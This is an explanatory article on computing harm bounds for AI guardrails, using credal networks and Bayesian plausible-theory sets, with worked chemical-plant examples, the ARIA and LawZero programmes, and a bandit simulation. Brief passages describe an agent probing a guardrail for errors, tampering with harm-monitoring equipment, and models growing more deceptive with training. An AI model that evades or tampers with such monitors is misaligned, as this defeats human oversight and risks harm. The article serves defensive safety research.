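# Computing harm bounds with credal networks and with amortized neural posteriors

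## Sets of probabilities, Bayesian posteriors and the safety programmes that use them

A harm bound is a claimed upper limit on the true probability that an action will cause harm. Researchers in AI safety want to use such bounds in a guardrail, a procedure that screens an AI system's actions before they take effect. When the system proposes an action, a separate checker computes the harm bound for that action in its present context, and the guardrail rejects the action if the bound exceeds a threshold chosen by people. Computing the bound is harder than choosing the threshold, because the true probability of harm depends on facts that nobody fully knows.

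There are two main ways to handle that ignorance. One is to describe it by a set of probability distributions and take the worst case over the set. The other is to give each hypothesis about the world a probability given the data, and train a neural network to approximate those probabilities. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) explain that the check has to happen while the system runs because nobody can test every possible pair of query and output in advance. They treat harm as a yes-or-no variable, so the same method works for any definition of harm that can be expressed as an event.

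### Sets of probabilities

Suppose that an AI system running a chemical plant proposes to raise the pressure in a vessel, and that the main danger is a faulty pressure sensor. Based on some test records, the engineers are willing to say that the probability of a fault lies in [0.01, 0.05], but they have no grounds for preferring one value in that range to another. The probability distributions that fit this statement form a credal set, a set whose members all count as admissible descriptions of the same uncertainty. This differs from spreading belief evenly over the interval, which would commit the engineers to an average of 0.03 that they have no grounds for.

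The upper probability of an event is the largest probability that any distribution in the credal set gives it, and the lower probability is the smallest. Here a fault has upper probability 0.05 and lower probability 0.01. Most work assumes that credal sets are closed and convex, meaning roughly that the set includes its boundary and that any mixture of two distributions in the set is also in the set. The corners of such a set (its extreme points) determine the rest of it, and an event always reaches its upper probability at a corner. The credal set for a yes-or-no variable has at most two corners, but the set for a variable with three or more values can have any number.

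A real plant has many variables, and a table of joint probabilities for thirty yes-or-no variables would need more than a billion entries. A Bayesian network avoids such a table by using a directed graph without cycles. Each variable has a small table that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of its parents, which are the variables whose arrows point to it. Multiplying the matching entries gives the probability of any complete assignment of values to the variables. A credal network uses the same kind of graph but replaces the local tables with credal sets.

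The plant gives a credal network with two variables, an arrow leading from "fault" to "harm". Say that the probability of harm is 0.001 when the sensor works and somewhere in [0.1, 0.2] when it is faulty. Choosing one end of each interval produces four ordinary Bayesian networks:

| Probability of a fault | Probability of harm given a fault | Overall probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.00199 |
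| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.00299 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.00595 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.01095 |

The upper probability of harm is 0.01095, which exceeds the threshold of 0.01, so the guardrail rejects the action. The midpoints of the two intervals, 0.03 and 0.15, give a probability of 0.00547, so a guardrail that used them would have allowed the action.

Combining every choice of local distributions in this way gives a joint credal set called the strong extension of the network. Other joint sets are possible because independence can be defined in more than one way for sets of probabilities. Epistemic irrelevance, for instance, requires only that learning one variable leaves the credal set of another unchanged. It can allow more joint distributions than the strong extension does, and so give a higher upper probability for the same graph and intervals.

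### Theories and posteriors

A Bayesian starts from theories. A theory is one complete probabilistic hypothesis about how the data and any harm come about, and the true theory is the unknown one that generates the data. Each theory τ has a prior probability P(τ), its weight before anyone looks at the data D. The posterior is its probability afterwards:

P(τ | D) = P(τ) · P(D | τ) / Σ P(τ′) · P(D | τ′)

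The likelihood P(D | τ) is the probability of the observed data if τ were true, and the denominator sums over all theories under consideration.

Two theories of the sensor, one with a fault rate of 0.01 and one with 0.05, each have a prior of one half. For simplicity, the probability of harm given a fault is 0.2 under both. The engineers then inspect 100 sensors and find two faults. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is about 0.69 for the low-rate theory and about 0.31 for the high-rate theory. The posterior predictive is the probability of an event averaged over theories, weighted by the posterior. For harm, it is 0.69 × 0.00299 + 0.31 × 0.01095, or about 0.0054, well under the threshold.

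Yet if the high-rate theory is true, the action's risk is above the threshold. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this problem by imagining a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well, but only one of whom is right. Averaging their predictions amounts to a vote, in which the correct member may be in the minority. Taking the most pessimistic member's prediction gives an upper bound on the correct member's prediction. Real committee members are not equally credible, so Bengio and colleagues correct for how plausible each theory is. One way is to take the worst case over a plausible set, which contains only the theories whose posterior is high enough. A theory with posterior 0.31 would surely belong to this set, and the guardrail would again reject the action.

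So the Bayesian route can also end in a maximum over a set. The engineers chose the credal network's interval by judgement, whereas data and prior together determine which theories remain plausible. Neither maximum is a reliable bound if the truth lies outside its set. If the real fault rate is 0.08 and the harm probabilities are unchanged, the action leads to harm with probability 0.017, which is above the largest number in either calculation. The assumption that rules this out in the Bayesian case is called realizability. It holds when the true theory is among those considered and has positive prior probability.

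Amortized inference does most of its computation once, while training a network, so that each later query takes only about one pass through the network. The result is an approximate posterior q(τ | D), which can be crude. Bengio and colleagues note that in the simplest case q puts all its weight on the most probable theory. In the sensor example, the estimated harm probability would then be 0.00299, with no contribution from the high-rate theory.

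### Guaranteed-safe AI and the Safeguarded AI programme

Checking actions against a computed bound is part of a wider framework, guaranteed-safe AI, which David Dalrymple and co-authors set out in 2024. Bengio and colleagues summarise it as having three parts. A world model describes how the relevant part of the world behaves, and may itself be a distribution over hypotheses. A safety specification defines which outcomes are unacceptable. A verifier is a computable procedure that checks whether an action or policy violates the specification. In the plant, the credal network is the world model, the specification is that the probability of harm must stay below 0.01, and the verifier is the program that finds the maximum.

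The largest programme built on this framework is Safeguarded AI, at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of research and development. ARIA (2025) put the programme's backing at £59 million. Its founding document, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI that models the consequences of another AI's behaviour and keeps that behaviour within an agreed specification. Dalrymple wanted a gatekeeper because testing gives weak assurance, since an AI that shows no problems on a set of test questions may still cause problems on others. His sample specification requires the probability that someone is harmed who would have been unharmed had the AI done nothing to stay below 10⁻⁴. The verifier needs a world model to check such a limit, because the limit refers to events in the world and nobody can check it from the AI's inputs and outputs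 alone.

ARIA's commitment to sets of distributions is tentative. Dalrymple asked for a framework that covers both Bayesian uncertainty, which probabilities express, and Knightian uncertainty, to which no one can attach probabilities. He reasoned that some spaces of possibilities come with no probability measure, so a modeller who insists on one has to invent it. In an appendix of draft research questions, he raised convex sets of subprobability distributions as something to investigate. The total probability in such a distribution may be less than one, to allow for processes that never finish. Participants in the programme's first workshop pointed out that the order of operations matters in the known constructions, which is inconvenient for probabilistic programming.

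ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the April 2024 call for proposals on theory, has the clearest description of credal sets, calling them an "elegant baseline combination of probabilistic and nondeterministic uncertainty". (Nondeterminism here means several possible outcomes with no probabilities attached.) The call defines correctness by the worst case, requiring the probability of harm to stay within a societal risk limit for every model in a class. But it lists imprecise probability, the study of sets and intervals of probabilities, as only one of more than ten welcome themes, and ARIA said it was open to other approaches. ARIA later funded people who know the field, and the programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, lists imprecise probability among the expertise of its theory teams.

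For a time the programme also planned to use neural approximations. In a revised edition of the thesis, subtitled "Constructing safety by design", Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, conceded that exact reasoning over a world model "may be intractable" and named amortized inference as one remedy. He listed three kinds of safety check that would qualify:

- an adversarial search for the worst way of resolving whatever the model leaves nondeterministic;
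- amortized inference with convergence guarantees that hold after a finite amount of computation;
- a sound upper bound on the probability of violating the specification, together with a certificate that a simple program can check.

ARIA never built this part. In ARIA's November 2025 interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than he expected and that many of the capabilities he had meant to fund would probably arrive anyway. ARIA stopped selecting a machine-learning team shortly before applications closed. It based that decision on where it judged money would do most good, so the decision is not evidence that the checks would have failed.

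The current plan dates from May 2026. Ammann, who now directs the programme, reports in *Safeguarded AI* that ARIA moved the £18 million meant for machine learning into mathematical tools for modelling and verification, that funding for those tools is fully allocated, and that the programme runs until the end of 2027. Another reason she gives for the change is that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely. The first applications are in cybersecurity, where a proof that code is correct may involve no probabilities at all. Ammann still wants a framework with room for both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty, and she describes expanding from "deterministic to probabilistic to imprecise probabilistic models". Her thesis does not mention credal sets by name, so they are only a natural candidate for what ARIA describes.

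### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, leads the other programme, which is based at LawZero, a Montréal non-profit he founded in 2025. He also joined Safeguarded AI as its scientific director, as the German magazine t3n reported in *„Nicht in den Abgrund hineinfahren“*.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose an AI that explains the world without pursuing aims in it. It consists of a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine, which answers questions with probabilities. They foresee it being used as a tool for scientists, as an aid to building more advanced AI safely, and as a guardrail. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability of various harms from an action that another AI proposes, and block the action if the risk exceeds what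 people are prepared to tolerate.

Bengio and colleagues aim for a single posterior over theories. They stress that their training objective has exactly one optimal solution, the correct conditional probabilities, and that more computing power brings the network closer to it. They contrast this with current systems, which in some experiments have become more prone to deception with more training. But someone who runs a guardrail needs to know the error with the amount of computation actually used, and this cannot be derived from the existence of a unique optimum or from improvement as computation grows.

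### Why the cost of computation matters

A verifier of this kind may have to run before every action. Dalrymple's founding thesis describes one design in which the verifier must certify each time that a simple backup controller could still bring the system to a safe state afterwards. If certification fails or runs out of time, the backup takes over. A slow verifier therefore does not make the system unsafe, but one that always runs out of time leaves the backup permanently in charge, and Dalrymple specifies that the backup does nothing except keep the system safe. Operators would be tempted to switch off a verifier that cannot compute its bound in time, and the system would then lose its protection.

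The accuracy required adds to the computation. An agent that takes 10,000 actions, each with a harm probability of 10⁻⁴, causes one harm on average, so thresholds for single actions have to be very small. An error of 0.001 is negligible in most uses of machine learning, but it is ten times a threshold of 10⁻⁴.

Complexity theorists measure a problem's difficulty by how computing time grows with the problem's size, and some of their terms matter for harm bounds. P contains the yes-or-no questions that some algorithm answers in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. NP contains the questions where every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. One example is whether some setting of 100 switches satisfies a list of rules. A computer can check one setting quickly, but there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible settings. A problem is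 NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and no known algorithm solves all cases of such a problem in polynomial time.

PP is a class of counting problems. A typical one is to decide whether more than half of all the settings satisfy the rules, so finding one that does is not enough. Inference in an ordinary Bayesian network is in PP, because deciding whether the probability of harm exceeds 0.01 means adding up the probabilities of all the situations in which harm occurs. NP^PP covers searches in which checking each candidate is itself a counting problem. Most theorists believe that these classes differ, but no one has proved it.

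The worst case over a credal network has exactly the NP^PP form. A candidate is one choice of corner for every local credal set, and checking it means running inference in the resulting Bayesian network. The plant had four candidates. Twenty variables with two yes-or-no parents each are enough to produce a network with 80 intervals in its tables, which has 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴, candidates. Approving an action requires that no candidate exceeds the threshold, so finding a single one that does is enough to reject the action.

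The Bayesian approach also faces a combinatorial explosion, because the denominator of Bayes' rule sums over all theories. Even if a theory is just a directed acyclic graph on ten variables, there are about 4 × 10¹⁸ theories. Finding the probability of harm under each one may then require a separate counting computation. Amortized inference does much of this work in advance, but it cannot remove the difficulty. A neural network of practical size that gave exact answers to every instance of an NP-hard problem in one quick pass would disprove a conjecture that nearly all complexity theorists accept.

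These are statements about the worst case. Some credal networks with simple enough graphs have fast exact algorithms, and a posterior over a few dozen theories can be computed directly. In other cases both methods have to approximate, and the comparison between them depends on the direction and size of their errors and on whether anyone can detect them.

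## Choosing which bound on harm to compute

Nobody can judge an approximation without knowing which quantity it approximates, and several quantities could serve as a harm bound. They can differ widely on the same data. Suppose that five theories could explain the records from the chemical plant, and that the engineers know the posterior exactly:

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product |
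|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.001 | 0.0006 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.002 | 0.0005 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 |

The posterior predictive is the sum of the last column, 0.0331. Engineers who accept the prior should use this number to weigh the action's expected costs against its benefits. But as in the sensor example, the true probability of harm may be higher. The posterior gives a 5% chance that theory 4 or theory 5 is true, in which case the probability of harm is at least 0.5. The difference matters most when an agent repeats an action. Based on the predictive, we would expect about three harms in 100 repetitions, but there would be about 50 if theory 4 is true and probably none if theory 1 is. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) base LawZero's newer guardrail on a predicted increase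 in harm that is averaged in this way, and they state its safety relative to the posterior rather than the true theory.

The upper probability over a credal set ignores the posterior weights. If the engineers admit all five theories, it is 0.9, and if they leave out theory 5, it is 0.5. The data affect the answer only by helping them decide which theories to admit. (In a credal network, the cost of finding the maximum also depends on the graph.)

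Bengio and colleagues look for an option between these two in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, 2025). They prove that, under certain conditions, the harm probability given by a pessimistic but plausible theory bounds the true harm probability.

### A bound for independent data

Their first bound, Proposition 3.3, applies when the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior by the harm probability it predicts, picks the theory with the largest product, and uses that theory's harm probability as the bound. In the example, theory 4 has the largest product, so the bound is 0.5.

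The proof takes two steps. With enough independent data, the posterior of the true theory τ* becomes larger than that of any other theory and stays so. Let τ̃ be the theory that the guardrail picks, and write h(τ) for the probability of harm under τ. Then

P(τ* | D) · h(τ̃) ≥ P(τ̃ | D) · h(τ̃) ≥ P(τ* | D) · h(τ*)

The first inequality holds because τ* has the largest posterior, and the second because τ̃ has the largest product. Dividing by P(τ* | D) gives h(τ̃) ≥ h(τ*).

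The proposition guarantees that some number of independent observations is enough, but it gives no way to find that number. If theory 5 is true, its posterior of 0.01 is not yet the highest, and the bound of 0.5 is below the true probability of 0.9. The engineers could not tell this from the table.

The waiting time depends on how much the theories' predictions differ. Suppose the sensors' true fault rate is 0.05 and a rival theory puts it at 0.01. Each inspection then raises the logarithm of the ratio of the true theory's posterior to its rival's by about 0.041 on average. If the true theory started with a prior 100 times smaller than its rival's, the two posteriors become equal after about 110 inspections. This calculation requires knowing which theory is true.

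The result also requires that no two theories assign the same probabilities to all observations, since data could never distinguish between them. It also requires independent data, which an agent that learns as it acts rarely has, because each observation influences its next action and so what it observes afterwards.

### How far the true theory's posterior can fall

When the data are not independent, Bengio and colleagues start from a weaker result, Proposition 4.2. With probability at least 1−δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior. For example, if the true theory has a prior of 0.1 and δ is 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that its posterior never falls below 0.005.

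The argument uses the quantity W, which is 1 divided by the posterior of the true theory. If the two sensor theories each have a prior of one half and the high fault rate, 0.05, is true, W starts at 2. Finding a faulty sensor, which has probability 0.05, raises the posterior to 0.833 and lowers W to 1.2. Finding a working one, which has probability 0.95, lowers the posterior to about 0.490 and raises W to about 2.042. The average of W after one inspection is 0.05 × 1.2 + 0.95 × 2.042, which is 2 again.

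Bayes' rule produces this result in general. For a new observation z, the new value of W is

W′ = Σⱼ P(τⱼ | D) · P(z | τⱼ, D) / [P(τ* | D) · P(z | τ*, D)]

The average of W′ is the sum over all z of W′ times the true probability of z, P(z | τ*, D). That probability cancels, leaving the posterior predictive probability of z in the numerator. These predictive probabilities add up to at most 1, so the average of W′ is at most 1 / P(τ* | D), the old value of W. This makes W a supermartingale, a process that never rises on average.

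Under Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity reaches λ times its average with probability at most 1/λ. Ville's inequality, which *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (2025) describes as a generalization of Markov's to non-negative supermartingales, gives the same limit for the whole future of the process, so the probability that W ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. Proposition 4.2 follows because W is the inverse of the posterior.

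The constant cannot be improved in general. Bengio and colleagues construct a case with two theories, where the first observation has probability δ under the true theory and probability 1 under its rival. Both theories predict all later observations equally well. With δ = 0.05 and a prior of 0.1 on the true theory, there is a 5% chance that the true theory's posterior drops to about 0.0055 after the first observation and stays there.

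### Two bounds for data of any kind

Proposition 4.3 turns this into a harm bound. As long as the true theory's posterior is at least δ times its prior, the true probability of harm is at most the largest product in the table divided by δ · P(τ*). In the example, with δ = 0.05 and a prior of 0.1 on the true theory, the bound is 0.02 / 0.005 = 4, which is vacuous because a probability can't exceed 1. The bound would fall below a threshold of 0.01 only if every product in the table were below 0.00005. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this bound can be much larger than 1.

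Proposition 4.5 avoids the division. It ranks the theories by posterior and adds up the posteriors from the top down to each theory, including the theory itself. A theory belongs to the plausible set if its own posterior is at least α times this running total. The harm bound is the largest harm probability in the set. For theories 3, 4 and 5 the running totals are 0.95, 0.99 and 1, which gives these results:

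| α | Theories in the plausible set | Harm bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 to 3 | 0.03 |
| 0.03 | 1 to 4 | 0.5 |
| 0.0049 | 1 to 5 | 0.9 |

The bound holds with probability at least 1−δ if α is less than δ · P(τ*). By Proposition 4.2, the true theory's posterior then stays above α with at least that probability. When it does, the true theory is always in the set, because no running total exceeds 1, and so the maximum over the set is at least as large as the true theory's harm probability.

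For δ = 0.05 and a prior of 0.1, α must be below 0.005, so only the last row meets the condition. The first row would need δ above 0.5, so its guarantee would hold with probability below 0.5. An engineer who picked α = 0.05 because 0.03 looked like a reasonable answer would give up nearly all of the protection.

In return, Proposition 4.5 covers every time step and every possible action at once. An agent that studies the guardrail and searches for errors in it still cannot exceed the bound, provided that the posterior is exact. An erroneous posterior may leave out the true theory. The failure probability δ also counts only once for the whole run, so if the guardrail approves n actions, each with a bound of at most c, the probability that any of them causes harm is at most δ + nc.

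Keeping several theories also helps against tampering. One theory might describe when harm occurs, and another when the monitoring equipment records harm. The two predict the same data while the equipment works, so that data can't change the ratio of their posteriors. A guardrail that relied only on the more probable theory might use the wrong one indefinitely. For small enough α, the plausible set very probably contains both theories until the equipment first fails. If the theory of when harm occurs counts interference with the equipment as harm, a guardrail that uses the whole set can reject the first attempt to interfere.

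### Assumptions about the theories

All these results require a countable collection of theories, meaning one that could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without leaving any out. Such a collection can be very broad in principle, since the set of all computer programs is countable, but it cannot include every fault rate between 0 and 1. If the engineers spread their prior evenly over that range, each exact rate has prior probability zero, so no positive α is below δ times that probability. They could use a grid of rates instead, but the true rate may then fall between two grid points.

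That would violate realizability, which the results also require. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the problem with a fair coin and two theories, one biased toward heads and the other equally biased toward tails. The log of the ratio of their posteriors follows a random walk. Each theory's posterior comes arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1 infinitely often, so the guardrail would swing between near certainty in one wrong theory and near certainty in the other.

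Even when realizability holds, whoever sets α has to know how small the true theory's prior might be. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), who introduced the plausible set in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below that prior and concede that the programmers will have to estimate it. One standard prior they mention halves a theory's weight for each extra bit in the program that describes it. A true theory described by a 100-bit program would then have a prior of roughly 10⁻³⁰, and α would have to be smaller still.

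A related set doesn't need this estimate. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, compare each theory's posterior with its own prior and keep the theory if the posterior is more than δ times the prior. The same supermartingale argument shows that the true theory stays in this set forever with probability at least 1−δ. Suppose the priors of theories 1 to 5 were 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3. Theory 5 has fallen from 0.3 to 0.01, a factor of 30. With δ = 0.05, the set excludes any theory that has fallen by a factor of 20 or more, so it excludes theory 5 and the harm bound is 0.5. To cover every theory with these priors at the same level of confidence, Proposition 4.5 needs α below 0.005, so it keeps theory 5 and gives a bound of 0.9.

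This method also works for a continuous range of theories, because the ratio of posterior density to prior density is well defined even though each single theory has probability zero. With a uniform prior on the fault rate, two faults in 100 inspections and δ = 0.05, the set runs from about 0.0003 to about 0.113. It includes the rate of 0.08, which lay outside the engineers' original interval. If the probability of harm is 0.2 with a fault and 0.001 without one, the harm bound is about 0.0235, so the guardrail rejects the action.

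The drawback of the ratio test is that improbable theories are harder to exclude. A theory with a prior of one in a million stays in the set until its posterior falls to one in twenty million. The set can also be infinite, whereas the set in Proposition 4.5 is always finite. I would still consider the ratio test first when nobody can defend a lower limit on the true theory's prior.

Some sets of this type need no posterior. *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* reviews a construction from 1970 that compares each theory's predictions with those of a running estimate based only on earlier data. Poor estimates make the set larger but do not invalidate it. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses similar arguments to find sets of transition probabilities that remain valid at all times, for models in which the next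 state depends on both an agent's choices and chance.

### The Bayesian route to a credal maximum

If the theories in the plausible set are used as the corners of a credal set, the upper probability of harm over that credal set is exactly the bound in Proposition 4.5. To provide this guarantee, a guardrail therefore has to maximize the probability of harm over a credal set. This maximization gives a plausible theory with posterior 0.01 as much weight as one with posterior 0.60.

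The earlier paper *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an agent that selects world models from most to least probable until their combined posterior probability exceeds β. The agent then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward across those models. In the five-theory example, a β of 0.9 would select three theories and a β of 0.98 would select four. Cohen and Hutter contrast this with older work on robust decision-making, which takes the worst case over errors in transition probabilities. That work assumes that the probabilities are approximately known everywhere, but learning them would require the agent to visit the failures it should avoid.

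Bengio and colleagues remark that approximating the plausible set, by amortization or by random sampling, is much harder than approximating the posterior alone. The example suggests why. Suppose a program draws 100 theories at random from the exact posterior. Theory 5 has a 37% chance of never appearing. Its absence lowers the predictive by about 0.009 but the maximum from 0.9 to 0.5.

The number of theories adds to the difficulty. If the most probable theory has posterior 0.6, the set can contain at most about a hundred theories when α is 0.0049, but about 50,000 when α is 10⁻⁵. The guardrail has to find the most pessimistic of them for each new action. Bengio and colleagues leave efficient search as an open problem, but suggest training a network to sample theories at a low "temperature", which concentrates the samples on the highest-scoring ones.

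### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds in a small simulation in which an agent chooses among ten slot-machine arms. Each arm has a known list of ten random bits. Its mean reward is the number of positions where both its list and a hidden ten-bit vector, shared by all arms, have a one. The actual reward varies around this mean with a variance of 1. Each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible hidden vectors serves as a theory, and the agent begins with equal belief in all of them.

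If a reward exceeds a fixed limit, the bandit explodes and the episode ends in a "death". The limit is the best arm's mean reward, averaged over random set-ups. Seeking reward therefore raises the risk of harm, as it might for a company whose most profitable actions are also the most dangerous. The agent favours arms with a high expected reward under its posterior. An episode lasts at most 25 steps and ends early if the guardrail rejects all ten arms.

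Four guardrails took part. Two used Propositions 3.3 and 4.5, a third used the posterior predictive, and a fourth "cheated" by using the harm probability under the true theory. Each rejected an arm when its figure exceeded a threshold. Over 10,000 episodes, the results were as follows:

| Guardrail | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| True theory (cheating) | Almost none at strict thresholds, many at 0.1 | Generally higher than with the posterior predictive |
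| Posterior predictive | None at strict thresholds, frequent at looser ones | Generally lower than with the true theory |
| Proposition 4.5, α near 1 | Frequent | Higher up to a point, then lower as early deaths cut episodes short |
| Proposition 4.5, middling α | Similar to the posterior predictive, sometimes more and sometimes fewer | Similar to the posterior predictive, sometimes lower and sometimes higher |
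| Proposition 4.5, α near 0 | Few | Low |
| Proposition 3.3 | Few | Low |

Deaths occurred at a threshold of 0.1 even with perfect knowledge of the risks. If every action has a harm probability of 0.1, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 steps is about 93%.

The low reward at small α follows from the set-up. Before the first pull, all 1,024 vectors have the same posterior, so any α below 1/1,024 puts every one of them in the plausible set. The most pessimistic vector is all ones, which gives a typical arm with five ones a mean reward of 5. The explosion limit is about 4.1, so the guardrail puts the arm's harm probability at about 0.8. Yet an arm with a true mean of 2.5, the average in this game, explodes on only about 5% of pulls. At a threshold of 0.1, the guardrail accepts only arms with at most two ones. In more than half of all episodes no arm qualifies, so the game ends before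 the agent has learned anything.

Proposition 4.5 gives no guarantee when α is 1/1,024 or more, and 95% confidence requires α below about 0.00005. The guarantee therefore applies only at values of α where the guardrail blocks most of what the agent could do.

In a separate run without rejections or deaths, Bengio and colleagues counted how often the maximum over the plausible set was at least as high as the true probability of harm. For larger α, this happened much more often than the theory guarantees, but mainly on fairly safe actions. For actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low. Tests of a harm bound should therefore report the success rate on dangerous actions separately, because failures matter most there and a good overall rate can hide them.

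With only 1,024 vectors, a computer can update the posterior by going through every theory after each reward. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio describes the experiments as toy settings in which the Bayesian calculations can be exact. The experiments test the decision rules but leave open whether a neural network could supply the posterior. One of Bengio's co-authors, introducing the work on a discussion forum, agreed that obtaining such a posterior is the hard part.

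### Reducing over-caution

More data does not always fix an overcautious guardrail, because some simple theories may fit even an arbitrarily large dataset and still predict harm from harmless actions. If the guardrail rejects those actions, it also prevents the agent from collecting the evidence that would refute the theories. Bengio and colleagues list this as their first open problem and suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour.

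Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent can let a mentor choose the action at any step. They prove that the value of the agent's policy eventually at least nearly matches that of the mentor's, while the probability of asking for help goes to zero. In the proof, they show that the most probable theories all converge in total variation distance to the truth about the future the agent actually faces. The pessimism therefore fades for the kinds of action that the agent and its mentor take, though it may persist for actions that neither has tried.

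Cohen and colleagues' imitation learner asks for help when it is uncertain, rather than refusing to act. It gives each action the smallest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator what to do. In a toy example, the learner recommended restaurants to a travel agency's clients, who would leave if the recommendations stopped matching their tastes. With about half a million models and α set to 10⁻¹⁴, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, and no client left. A very small α can therefore be workable when someone is available to answer, but a guardrail that must decide within milliseconds cannot wait for a person.

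## Which set-valued models can be solved exactly

A guardrail that has to decide within milliseconds can use an exact bound only if it can find the maximum over its credal set in that time. If the plausible set contains a few dozen theories, it can try each one. A credal network usually has far too many combinations of corners of its local credal sets to try them all. An exact answer may still be feasible, depending on the shape of the graph, the number of values per variable, and the definition of independence.

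### A network with two causes of harm

Suppose the engineers build a fuller model of the plant with two possible causes of harm, a faulty pressure sensor (F) and an obstructed relief valve (O). Each has an arrow to harm, and there is no arrow between them.

| Probability | Interval |
|---|---|
| F | [0.01, 0.05] |
| O | [0.1, 0.3] |
| Harm given both F and O | [0.6, 0.9] |
| Harm given F only | [0.05, 0.1] |
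| Harm given O only | [0.001, 0.01] |
| Harm given neither | 0 |

Five of these entries are intervals, so there are 2⁵ = 32 ways to choose one end of each. Write f and o for the probabilities of F and O, and h₁, h₂ and h₃ for the three uncertain harm probabilities in the order of the table. Then

P(harm) = f · o · h₁ + f · (1 − o) · h₂ + (1 − f) · o · h₃

The largest of the 32 results comes from taking every interval at its upper end:

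0.05 × 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.01985

This is almost twice the threshold of 0.01, so the guardrail rejects the action. The midpoints of the intervals give 0.0074, which would have passed. Of the 32 combinations, only the eight with both f and o at their upper ends exceed the threshold.

### Why the worst case lies at a corner

We only need to try the ends of the intervals because the formula is linear in each probability separately. For example, with the other four probabilities at their upper ends, the probability of harm is 0.003 + 0.337f, a straight line whose highest point on [0.01, 0.05] is at one end. From any point inside the intervals, we can therefore move the five probabilities to an end one at a time without lowering the result, so some combination of ends gives a probability of harm at least as high as that point does.

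The same argument works for variables with more than two values, because a linear function on a polygon or a higher-dimensional polytope also reaches its maximum at a corner. The strong extension also contains mixtures of Bayesian networks, but a mixture's probability of harm is an average of its members' probabilities, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. In *Thirty years of credal networks*, Mauá and Cozman (2020) prove the general theorem for credal networks whose local sets have finitely many corners. They also prove that every combination of local corners is a corner of the strong extension, so no combination is redundant for all queries.

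The theorem also covers conditional probabilities. Each is a ratio of two linear functions of any one local probability, so it either rises or falls all the way along that probability's interval. But the worst corner may mix upper and lower ends. Suppose harm has occurred and the engineers want the upper probability that the sensor was faulty. The answer is about 0.990, with O and harm given O only at their lower ends and everything else at its upper end. Moving O to its upper end would give only 0.984, so a program that always picks upper ends would get this query wrong.

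### How fast the corners multiply

The number of combinations grows even faster when variables have more than two values. In *Inference in Polytrees with Sets of Probabilities*, first presented in 2003, da Rocha, Cozman and de Campos (2012) consider three variables with four values each, two of which are the parents of the third. Each parent has one credal set, and the child has 16, one for each pair of parent values. If all 18 sets have four corners, there are 4¹⁸ combinations, or about 69 billion. For a larger polytree of three-valued variables, with three corners per set, they count 3⁶⁹, or about 8 × 10³².

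Even one credal set can have too many corners to list. If a variable has 21 values and the engineers cap the probability of 20 of them at 1/21, the set takes only 20 inequalities to describe but has 2²⁰ corners, about a million. *Probabilistic Inference in Credal Networks* (Mauá, de Campos and colleagues, 2014) gives the general form of this example and also its opposite, a set with few corners that takes exponentially many inequalities to describe. Programs that need the corners and programs that need the inequalities can therefore differ greatly in speed on the same model.

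A problem with many corners can still be easy to solve exactly. A chain of 100 yes-or-no variables, each with an arrow to the next, can have 199 intervals and so about 8 × 10⁵⁹ corners, but a computer can find the exact upper probability for the chain's last variable almost instantly.

### The 2U algorithm

Enrico Fagiuoli and Marco Zaffalon published 2U, the algorithm that makes this possible, in 1998. It works on polytrees in which every variable has two values. 2U builds on Judea Pearl's method for ordinary Bayesian networks, which computes a few numbers, called messages, at each variable and uses them in the calculation for its neighbours. In a credal network, a message has a range of possible values. If the variable has only two values, this range is an interval, so 2U needs to keep only the two ends.

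In the two-cause network, 2U takes the upper end of each harm probability and compares four results:

| | o = 0.1 | o = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| f = 0.01 | 0.00279 | 0.00637 |
| f = 0.05 | 0.00995 | 0.01985 |

The largest is the exact upper probability. A similar comparison of the lower ends gives a lower probability of 0.00115. If harm led to an evacuation, the calculation for evacuation would use the interval [0.00115, 0.01985] and could ignore the 32 combinations behind it. The number of comparisons at each variable depends on how many neighbours it has, so the total grows slowly with the size of the network. When there are observations, 2U also computes intervals from child to parent for the ratio of the observation's probabilities under the parent's two values.

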